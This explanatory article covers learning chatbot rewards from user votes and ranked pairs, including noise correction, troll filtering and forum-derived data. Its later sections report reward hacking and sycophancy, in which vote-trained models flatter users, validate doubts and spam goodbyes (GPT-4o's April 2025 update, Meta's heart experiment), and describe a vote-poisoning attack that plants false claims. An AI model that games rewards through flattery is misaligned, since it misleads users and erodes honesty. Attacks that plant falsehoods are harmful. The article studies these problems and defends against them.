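A single score per response can't always represent annotators' combined preferences. Three annotators might rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data compares all three pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training gives the responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

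Pukdee and colleagues determined exactly when a score exists. Each pair has some odds that the data lists $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser instead of the reverse. The Bradley-Terry model fits only if these odds always equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$ for some positive function $h$ of one response at a time. For example, if A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

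When the preferences break this rule, training still produces a score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting model approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual preferences, measured by average KL divergence over the pairs in the data. Pairs that appear often count more in this average, so a developer who mostly compares polite answers with rude ones may get a reward model that predicts those choices well but does badly on the rarer choice between a correct answer and a wrong one.

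They also identify two properties of a dataset that determine how quickly a model can learn from it. One is the margin, or how clearly people prefer one response in a pair to the other. The other is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the data contains no direct evidence about whether A is better than C. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the reward model has to generalise from the text to put those responses on a common scale.

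#### Noise among annotators

*CharacterFlywheel* tested how much disagreement among annotators matters. Three people independently chose the more engaging response in each of a set of response pairs from user conversations. The paper built three versions of the training data from these labels and tested the resulting reward models against the label of one randomly chosen annotator and against only those labels on which all three had agreed. The table gives the results for a reward model that reads both responses together.

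| Training labels | Accuracy against one annotator | Accuracy against unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Noisy labels did little harm in training, since conflicting labels partly cancel when a model learns from many of them. A single annotator per pair worked almost as well as a unanimous panel of three. The developers warn that this may not hold for factual work, because these labels judged how engaging a response was, which depends on taste.

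Noise in the test labels had a much larger effect. Training improved the results by about five points when measured against unanimous labels, but by only one or two against a single annotator's labels. Errors in the test labels explain most of this difference. If a share $e$ of the labels are wrong at random, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by $1-2e$, so when 30% are wrong, a gain of five points is measured as two. Unanimous pairs are also likely to be easier, which could account for part of the difference.

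The developers could measure this noise only because they showed the same pair to three people. A chatbot conversation usually has one user and receives at most one vote. Extra annotators can judge the response later, as they did for BlenderBot 3, but they can't recover what the user wanted or knew.

#### Pairs go out of date

Pairwise labels go out of date, as votes do. *CharacterFlywheel* trained a reward model on preferences collected up to September 2024. The model predicted 72.5% of the choices in September's batch, but only 57.2% in October's and 55.8% in November's. These batches came from annotators who judged finished conversations. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% in September to 50.3% in October, which is roughly chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy without lowering it on older batches.

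A developer who relies on ranked pairs therefore has to keep paying for new ones, while votes on the current model keep arriving at no extra cost.

### Turning forum scores into pairs

Forum votes can be converted into pairs because several people usually reply to the same post. The pairs have the advantage of a shared prompt, but which information about downvotes they keep depends on the method of conversion.

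#### Anthropic's preference-model pretraining

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic trained reward models first on forum pairs and then on smaller sets of human judgments. They made 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the losing text was suspected vandalism that an editor had reversed.

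For each Stack Exchange answer, they took the number of upvotes and computed

$$\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. They added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer, and gave every answer with a negative vote total a score of −1. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed. The logarithm prevents small differences between popular answers from counting for much, but the rounding is crude. Answers with 6 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and can't form a pair, while answers with 10 and 12 score 3 and 4 and can. An answer at −1 and one at −30 also receive the same score, so the method discards the severity of readers' disapproval.

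Each Reddit comparison paired two comments from the same point in a discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. The description mentions no control for posting time, so some comments may have won only because they had been up longer.

Pretraining on these pairs made large reward models learn faster from limited data on summaries, common sense and ethics. This pretraining worked best when Askell and colleagues first converted the pairs into separate good and bad labels. If A had beaten B, the model learned to score A higher with the word "GOOD" in front of it than with "BAD", and to do the reverse for B. After further training on 500 pairs, models pretrained on these labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the original rankings, and after 5,000 pairs the difference was 2 points.

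The researchers suspected that a detailed ranking is hard to unlearn when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this on 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. Pretraining on a slightly scrambled order helped a model learn the correct one, while pretraining on a badly scrambled order was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on labels that only divided the symbols into a good half and a bad half helped about as much as a moderately scrambled order.

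This is some evidence for vote-like labels, at least as preparation for other training. A coarse judgment may transfer better to new tasks because it contains fewer details that could be wrong there. But the forum labels came from comparisons, not from separate judgments of each answer.

#### DialogRPT

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, took more care over the circumstances of each vote. They trained DialogRPT, a group of models that rank possible replies in a conversation, on 133 million pairs. About 41 million of these compared Reddit replies by their votes. The rest compared replies by the number or length of follow-up discussions, or compared real replies with fake ones.

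Two replies could form a pair only if they responded to the same comment, were posted within an hour of each other, and had scores that differed by more than a set threshold. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could appear only as the losing reply, so a disliked reply could not become a good example just because the other reply was disliked even more.

The time limit reduces the advantage of early replies but doesn't remove it, because an hour is a long time in a busy discussion. Votes also measure something different from other reactions, since the correlation between a reply's vote score and the number of responses it drew was only 0.35. For the comment "I love NLP!", the model predicted the highest vote score for a reply that recommended a free textbook and the lowest for "Me too!". It predicted the longest discussion for a question about how the technology works.

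#### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses a stricter rule. It contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. A pair qualifies only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted earlier than the other, because an earlier comment may score higher just from having had more time to collect votes. One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the order, but the time recorded for each pair follows the rule described here.

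The rule makes the labels more reliable, but it discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, even when that comment was better. It could also introduce a bias. If later comments tend to be longer, or tend to correct other comments, a model may learn to prefer those features because the winner is almost always the later comment.

It doesn't remove herding either. The dataset's makers cite the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on artificial upvotes, and warn that people might have voted differently if they hadn't seen the current score. They also report that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on unrelated subjects such as cars.

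They recommend using only pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other, and limiting how many pairs come from one post. In their cooking data, this produced a more accurate model from fewer examples. But a ratio is an imperfect measure of certainty, since scores of 4 and 2 qualify with a difference of only two votes.

SHP is unsuitable for learning what readers dislike. Reddit starts each comment at a score of 1, and the dataset includes only comments with a score of at least 2. Even the less preferred comment in each pair therefore had more upvotes than downvotes from other readers. Ethayarajh and colleagues used these comments as "bad" examples when they split SHP's pairs to test KTO.

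#### What a net score hides

Net scores don't show how many readers disliked a reply, so a pair based on them can favour the reply with more downvotes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reply with 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes has a net score of 14. It would beat a second reply with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, which would score 10. For a developer who mainly wants to avoid bad outputs, the second reply might be the better example.

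The missing information is easy to recover if the site publishes the share of votes that are positive. With a net total $S$ and a positive share $u$ other than one half, the number of votes is

$$N = \frac{S}{2u-1}$$

A net total of 60 with 80% positive votes means 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes. SHP records the percentage of positive votes for the original posts but not for the comments in its pairs.

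A developer who wants to collect real negative examples from a forum should look for comments with a negative vote total, or a high share of downvotes where that figure is available, and compare them with other replies to the same post from about the same time.

### Costs and benefits

Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 rankings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a ranking cost about twice as much as a rating. They had to ask about each pair in both orders to detect a preference for whichever response came first. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of responses, so five responses need only five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten rankings. Human annotators cost far more than a language model, which is why curated datasets are usually much smaller than collections of votes.

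The table compares users' votes on a chatbot with pairs that a developer has chosen and paid annotators to label.

| | Users' votes | Curated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Users vote for free, but the developer has to filter and correct the votes. | The developer pays for every label and has to replace old ones as the model changes. |
| Volume | Few votes per message, but many in total on a popular product. Han and colleagues trained on 100,000 hearts. | Usually thousands to tens of thousands of pairs in the final training set, according to Askell and colleagues. |
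| Coverage | Real users and their own prompts, but only where people choose to vote. | Any prompt the developer selects, including those on which users seldom vote. Annotators may want different things from users. |
| Noise | High. Crowdworkers considered about half of BlenderBot 3's downvoted messages good, and most responses get one vote at most. | Also high. One annotator agreed with three others 62.7% of the time in Bansal and colleagues' test, but several people can label the same pair. |
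| Absolute information | Some, mixed with the effects of the prompt and the voter's standards. | None, unless annotators also judge each response separately. |
| Ease of manipulation | Easy, because anyone with an account can cast a false vote. | Harder, because the developer chooses the annotators and can check their labels against one another. |

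## Filtering mistaken and malicious votes

Some votes are random mistakes, such as when a user clicks the wrong thumb. Others reflect a systematic bias, such as when many users downvote a chatbot for correctly refusing a dangerous request. Some people also vote falsely on purpose. Collecting more votes averages out only the random mistakes.

### How wrong votes change the downvote rate

Suppose a share $q$ of some kind of response is truly bad. Users downvote good responses at a rate $e_g$ and upvote bad ones at a rate $e_b$. These two error rates are the flip rates. Among responses that receive a vote,

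$$P(\text{downvote}) = (1-q)\,e_g + q\,(1-e_b) = e_g + (1-e_g-e_b)\,q$$

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 votes, 10% are on bad responses. Users downvote 5% of the good responses by mistake and upvote 20% of the bad ones.

| | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good responses | 855 | 45 |
| 100 bad responses | 20 | 80 |

The formula gives a downvote rate of 12.5%, and 36% of the downvotes (45 of 125) are wrong, compared with 2.3% of the upvotes. The downvotes are far less reliable because there are nine good responses for every bad one, even though users in this example are four times as likely to misjudge a bad response as a good one.

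If the flip rates are the same for every kind of response, mistaken votes shrink the differences between kinds but keep their order. A kind that is bad 30% of the time would get 27.5% downvotes, still well above 12.5%. Chance typically moves these figures by three to five points with 100 votes on each kind, and by less than half a point with 10,000.

Suppose only 5% of a chatbot's refusals are bad, but users downvote 60% of the good ones because they dislike being refused. About 60% of all refusals then get downvoted, and collecting more votes only makes the developer more confident in that misleading rate. Deliberate false votes concentrated on one subject cause the same problem, because honest votes on other subjects don't offset them.

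The crowdworkers' checks of user votes on BlenderBot 3's messages give a rough idea of how often real votes are wrong. By the crowdworkers' standard, users downvoted about 37% of the good messages they voted on and upvoted about 16% of the bad ones. The 37% may overstate how often people misjudge good answers, because satisfied users may not have voted, which would make mistaken downvotes a larger share of the votes on good messages.

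### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rates can correct for them while training a vote-prediction model. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013. Let $\ell(\text{good})$ and $\ell(\text{bad})$ be the ordinary loss on a response if its true label were good or bad. The corrected losses for a downvote and an upvote are

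$$\tilde\ell(\text{down}) = \frac{(1-e_g)\,\ell(\text{bad}) - e_b\,\ell(\text{good})}{1-e_g-e_b}, \qquad \tilde\ell(\text{up}) = \frac{(1-e_b)\,\ell(\text{good}) - e_g\,\ell(\text{bad})}{1-e_g-e_b}$$

If good responses are downvoted 5% of the time and bad responses are upvoted 20% of the time, the corrected loss is $1.27\,\ell(\text{bad}) - 0.27\,\ell(\text{good})$ for a downvote and $1.07\,\ell(\text{good}) - 0.07\,\ell(\text{bad})$ for an upvote. When these losses are averaged over the votes on a good response, the $\ell(\text{bad})$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell(\text{good})$. The correction cancels the effects of wrong votes on average without identifying them. As *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) explains, minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels is therefore equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones.

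The method needs $e_g + e_b$ to be below 1 and both rates to be correct, as *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) assumes for its own version. If the rates summed to 1, good and bad responses would get the same share of downvotes, so the votes couldn't be used to tell them apart. Wrong rates are a more likely problem. If 10% of responses are bad and users downvote 10% of good responses, but the developer assumes they downvote only 5%, the developer will see downvotes on 17% of responses and conclude that 16% are bad.

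*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates the flip rates from the noisy labels. When $q = 0$, the downvote rate is $e_g$, so the training program uses the lowest predicted chance of a downvote among the responses as $e_g$. Similarly, it uses the lowest predicted chance of an upvote as $e_b$. This works if some responses are certainly good, others are certainly bad, and the flip rates are the same for all responses.

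The refusals break the last condition, because users downvote good refusals far more often than other good answers. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of the correction in which flip rates vary between examples, but the rates must still be supplied. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback such as clicks and likes, points out that the rates generally can't be determined from noisy feedback alone, and assumes a small set of clean labels for calibration. A developer would therefore have to pay people to check some votes on refusals.

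Another approach gives less weight to labels that the model rates as improbable, much as KTO does with extreme examples. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, developed a version of DPO in which a pair's influence falls to zero as its label becomes less probable under the model. Their method also estimates the share of wrong labels without clean data. They assume that a model that had learned the true preferences would give the wrong labels almost no probability. Scattered mistakes in ranked pairs may fit that assumption, but a bias shared by most voters does not, because the model will learn the bias and assign low probability to the correct votes.

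### Weighting votes by the chance of voting

Selection bias needs a different correction because it comes from votes that people never cast. The usual method is to weight each vote by one divided by the estimated chance that the user would vote. If users vote on 10% of creative-writing answers and 1% of database answers, each creative-writing vote gets a weight of 10 and each database vote gets a weight of 100, which restores the true mix of subjects.

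Weighting votes by voting rates doesn't correct the earlier comparison of two answering styles, in which the worse style got the better votes. Users voted on 1.4% of style A's answers and 1.8% of style B's. Weighting by those rates multiplies a style's upvotes and downvotes by the same number, so the negative shares stay at 36% and 11%. The method assumes that, for a given prompt and response, happy and unhappy users are equally likely to vote. It also needs every kind of response to have some chance of a vote, because weighting can only adjust votes that users cast.

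Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied feedback that is only ever positive, such as a user copying an answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act:

$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{like}) \times P(\text{act})$$

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate each factor. It counts an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to those estimates. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. But a copying rate of 10% could mean that users like 50% of answers and copy 20% of the ones they like, or that they like 20% and copy 50% of those, so the rate alone can't confirm the estimates.

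They tested the method on three datasets of responses with known labels, hiding some of the positive labels to simulate users who liked an answer but didn't vote. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
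| Same, weighted by the chance of acting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, combines a noise-corrected loss with weighting for feedback such as copies and upvotes. Weighting alone barely helped, and on HelpSteer it did worse than no correction, because it still treated a lack of feedback as a bad label. A developer who uses both methods has to estimate both the flip rates and the voting rates accurately. The simulation assumed that every positive signal was sincere, and Wang and colleagues leave misclicks to later work.

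### Finding users who vote falsely

Someone who votes falsely on purpose will often do so repeatedly, which gives the developer a record to examine. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested filters based on this idea at Meta. Their best one works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples into several groups.
2. For each group, train a model on the others and have it predict the withheld labels.
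3. Remove every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. Remove any remaining examples that disagree with the predictions.

A user's voting record helps distinguish trolls from honest users. If the checking model is right 90% of the time, it will disagree with 10% of an honest user's votes and with 74% of the votes of a troll who flips four votes in five. A single disagreement is weak evidence, so someone who has voted only once can't be judged this way. Over ten votes, though, a rule that rejects anyone with at least five disagreements would catch about 98% of such trolls and wrongly reject only 0.2% of honest users.

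Ju and colleagues tested the filters on labels marking messages as safe or unsafe, not on votes about a chatbot's answers. Crowdworkers had already labelled the messages, and the researchers simulated the trolls, who made up half of the users. One kind of troll flipped 80% of the labels. Another, which they call the gaslight troll, submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. The table gives the trained classifier's error rate on clean labels, which was 4% without trolls.

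| Filter | Label-flipping trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all trolls, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

Against label-flipping trolls, removing whole users worked less well than removing individual examples, because even these trolls labelled some examples correctly. Combining the two methods recovered most of the lost performance. Against gaslight trolls, none of the filters beat ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the hard messages for the checking model to learn from.

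They also tried to identify low-quality messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages again worked better than judging each message alone, but this test covered messages, not votes.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta then applied the filter to real votes to build BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of labels and measured how often each model matched the unanimous judgment of three crowdworkers.

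| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% |
| Users' votes after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered votes | 89.2% |

Filtering added only 1.3 points, which suggests that trolls weren't the main source of disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers' labels helped far more, although there were about a quarter as many. But crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which favours a model trained on their judgments.

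Rude users didn't necessarily cast false votes. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowdworkers judged that 36% of the messages downvoted as "off topic" in these conversations were good, compared with 39% in ordinary ones. Upvotes were less reliable in adversarial conversations, where 81% of upvoted messages were good, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. A developer who discarded every vote from a rude user would lose many accurate downvotes.

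The votes were most useful when they were first used to train a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot directly on the votes, using the CRINGE loss for downvoted messages. The share of responses that a reward model judged good rose only from 83.3% to 85.1%, and overlap with reference answers written by lab members fell. When they instead trained the chatbot on labels from a reward model that had learned from users' votes, the share reached 89.5% and the overlap rose slightly. Such a model can reduce the effect of isolated mistaken votes and label the messages nobody voted on.

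With a better reward model, also trained on crowdworkers' labels and safety data, the share was 90.4%, and a second round of training on the chatbot's new answers raised it to 94.5%. These two figures are probably inflated because the labels and the scores came from the same reward model. But human evaluators also rated 94.4% of the final BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

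### Planting false claims with votes

A more ambitious attacker may want a model to repeat one particular falsehood. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could achieve this with prompts and a few hundred votes. After training on the votes, language models with about seven billion parameters stated invented facts, repeated false financial news and wrote insecure code, including in contexts unlike those in which the attacker had voted. The attack worked with both KTO and DPO. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

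Hillel and colleagues list several reasons why developers had considered this unlikely. Votes from many other users should dilute one person's votes, training on preferences supposedly changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can rate the model's answers but can't write them. The experiments weaken the argument about dilution less than the other two, because the researchers used an existing dataset to simulate the honest votes, and malicious votes made up a larger share of the total than one person could supply on a popular chatbot. Dilution is still a weak defence for an obscure subject, where there may be hardly any honest votes.

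A developer can limit how much one account contributes on any subject and have someone check unfamiliar factual claims in upvoted answers before training on them. The developer should also compare the model's answers on those subjects before and after training, since general benchmarks can miss changes in them.

### Can a language model check the votes?

Checking votes by hand is slow, so a developer might ask a strong language model whether each downvoted answer is really bad and discard the votes it disagrees with. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users notice problems that language models miss, and this filter would remove the votes cast because of those problems.

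In their main experiment, one model inserted an error into a correct answer, such as removing the condition from the database command. A second model then wrote two revisions of the faulty answer, one with feedback about the error and one without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked a strong judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The judge picked the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, compared with 80.9% when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had written them.

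Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models struggle to judge errors they can't fix themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions and split the cases by whether Gemini had fixed the same error without help. Its accuracy was 87.7% on errors it had fixed alone and 72.2% on errors it had needed feedback to fix.

With feedback from real conversations, the judge picked the version labelled as fixed in only 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. These figures are less certain because the labels came from another model, which agreed only weakly with a human annotator. The experiments also used written feedback, not clicks, and tested whether a model could choose between two revisions, whereas a filter must decide whether a single answer deserved its downvote.

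Still, a filter can remove downvotes about subtle errors, the ones the developer most needs users to point out. In the earlier example, 10,000 votes would include 1,250 downvotes, of which 800 are correct and 450 mistaken. Suppose 600 of the correct downvotes concern obvious errors and 200 concern subtle ones, and a model-based filter keeps 90% of the first group, 40% of the second and 10% of the mistaken votes. The share of correct downvotes rises from 64% to 93%, but the filter discards 120 of the 200 votes about subtle errors. It is safer to have a human review the votes that conflict with the model's assessment.

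### Learning only from clear verdicts

A language model can instead read the user's reaction without judging the answer. Kongsilp tried this with the small shopping models described earlier. In these runs, a separate, frozen model chose each night's training examples by reading only the user's request, words and next action. An early version of this judge mistook remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval. In three of the five runs with that version, the shopping model collapsed after the first night and almost stopped buying anything.

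The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it counted as successes 1.0% of the cases where the user politely complained or gave up, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But it recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

One of the five runs with the stricter judge collapsed after learning from a single failed attempt on the first night. The other four did well for two weeks and then got worse. The table shows their scores out of 100 on unseen shopping tasks, along with the average for runs judged by the store's true score.

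| | Day 14 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Four runs with clear verdicts only | 53–60 | 9–22 |
| True score as judge | 63 | 62 |

Bad lessons probably did not cause the decay, since only 2 to 10% of the attempts accepted in these four runs were failures. A shortage of examples may have, since the strict judge accepted about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the true score. But models in another experiment had learned from even fewer examples and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the question open and proposes settling it by limiting the true-score runs to two lessons a day. Models that judged their own work also declined, and sooner.

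Clear verdicts didn't help when users couldn't see whether the task had succeeded. In a customer-service test, customers sincerely thanked the model after it had made the wrong change to a booking or order. The judge correctly classified their thanks as approval, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. It still fell to 13% when training used only conversations that had actually succeeded, so false approval explains only part of the decline.

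All the users in these experiments were simulated, but the customer-service result suggests that upvotes may be unreliable when real users can't inspect the work they're rating.

### Votes with a written reason

A written reason gives a reviewer something to verify. If a user writes that a database command has no condition, anyone who can read the command can check. BlenderBot 3's short menu of reasons already separated more reliable downvotes from less reliable ones, and free text can be much more specific.

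Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the detail in feedback matters when a model revises a faulty answer. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of errors fixed compared with revision without feedback.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to fix the error | +9.3 | +31.6 |
| Names the problem | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| States only that the answer is wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |

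The feedback in the last row is the closest to a bare downvote, and it helped about a third as much as a full explanation. The feedback in this test was always about a real error, so the test doesn't measure how well a model copes with mistaken complaints. The models also used the feedback only to revise their answers, not for training, though the researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training.

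Reasons also help to separate faults in a response from a user's personal wishes, which a bare downvote doesn't do. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A model trained on this as a general complaint would learn that ordinary pasta recipes are bad. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort negative feedback from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question. A human annotator checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

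There is some evidence from ranked preference data that stated reasons improve training itself. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on preferences with stated reasons was up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods on unfamiliar data. The reason helps the reward model learn what the person cared about when other features of the preferred option might explain the choice equally well.

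People can lie in a written reason too, but a specific lie is easier to check than a false click. Explained votes could also be used to estimate the flip rates required for corrected losses. Reviewers could check a sample of explained upvotes and downvotes on refusals, estimate how often users misjudge refusals, and apply those rates to votes without explanations. That would work only if people who explain their votes make the same mistakes as people who don't.

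## What models learn when they are trained to win votes

Training a model to win votes is unsafe even if mistaken and malicious votes are removed. People also sincerely upvote flattery, cheerfulness and friendly goodbyes, so a model can win more votes by producing those instead of better answers.

### How a correlation becomes a habit

A developer who uses a vote-prediction model as a reward trains the policy to score highly on it, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Suppose the vote-prediction model scores answers that open with praise for the user $\delta$ higher than equally good answers that don't. The best policy for this objective then satisfies

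$$\text{odds of praise under } \pi^* = \text{odds of praise under } \pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If the reference model opens with praise 10% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, the best policy does so 45% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and 94% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$. A small difference in predicted votes can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

The formula is the same whatever caused the difference in scores. In a chatbot's logs, goodbyes may attract upvotes because satisfied users say goodbye and the chatbot replies in kind. A vote-prediction model is then correct to give these replies high scores, but a policy trained on the scores can raise them by saying goodbye to users who have just arrived. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*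 (2026) explains sycophancy as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits features that happened to correlate with reward in the training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published a short explanation and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

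OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Such changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards the flattering answer by 0.08 points. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.04 points.

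OpenAI believes something similar happened. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the votes likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI established that it had added the vote reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic. Its explanation of how the reward led to the sycophancy is a judgment. Neither account describes training an otherwise identical model without the vote reward, which would isolate the effect of the votes. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) went further than OpenAI and reported that the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons.

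It's also unclear how new the use of votes was. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI had collected votes for years but appeared to be using them this way for the first time. But OpenAI says in its shorter account that votes are one of the signals it uses to shape its models' behaviour in general, so the update may have changed how it used them.

#### Why the tests missed it

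OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so if voters favoured flattery during training, they would have favoured it in the test too. A developer who trains on votes needs at least one test that doesn't depend on them.

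OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model before release, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

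OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In the shorter account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would correct the problem only if people eventually tire of flattery, and some may not.

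On June 12, 2026, the attorneys general of 42 US states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on the Meta AI chatbot, changing only the weight on predicted votes. They built their vote-prediction model from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It takes up to ten turns of conversation history, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's answer, and predicts whether the user will leave a heart.

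They used this model to train a much larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the larger model generated four candidate answers, and training used the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. The researchers trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

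| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart-prediction score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from real users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

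Hearts are so rare that even the 28% gain adds only about 280 per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many. The evidence for a gain is therefore strong for the aggressive version and fairly weak for the moderate one.

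#### What the extra hearts rewarded

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length stayed almost the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user greeted the chatbot, a high-scoring answer said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

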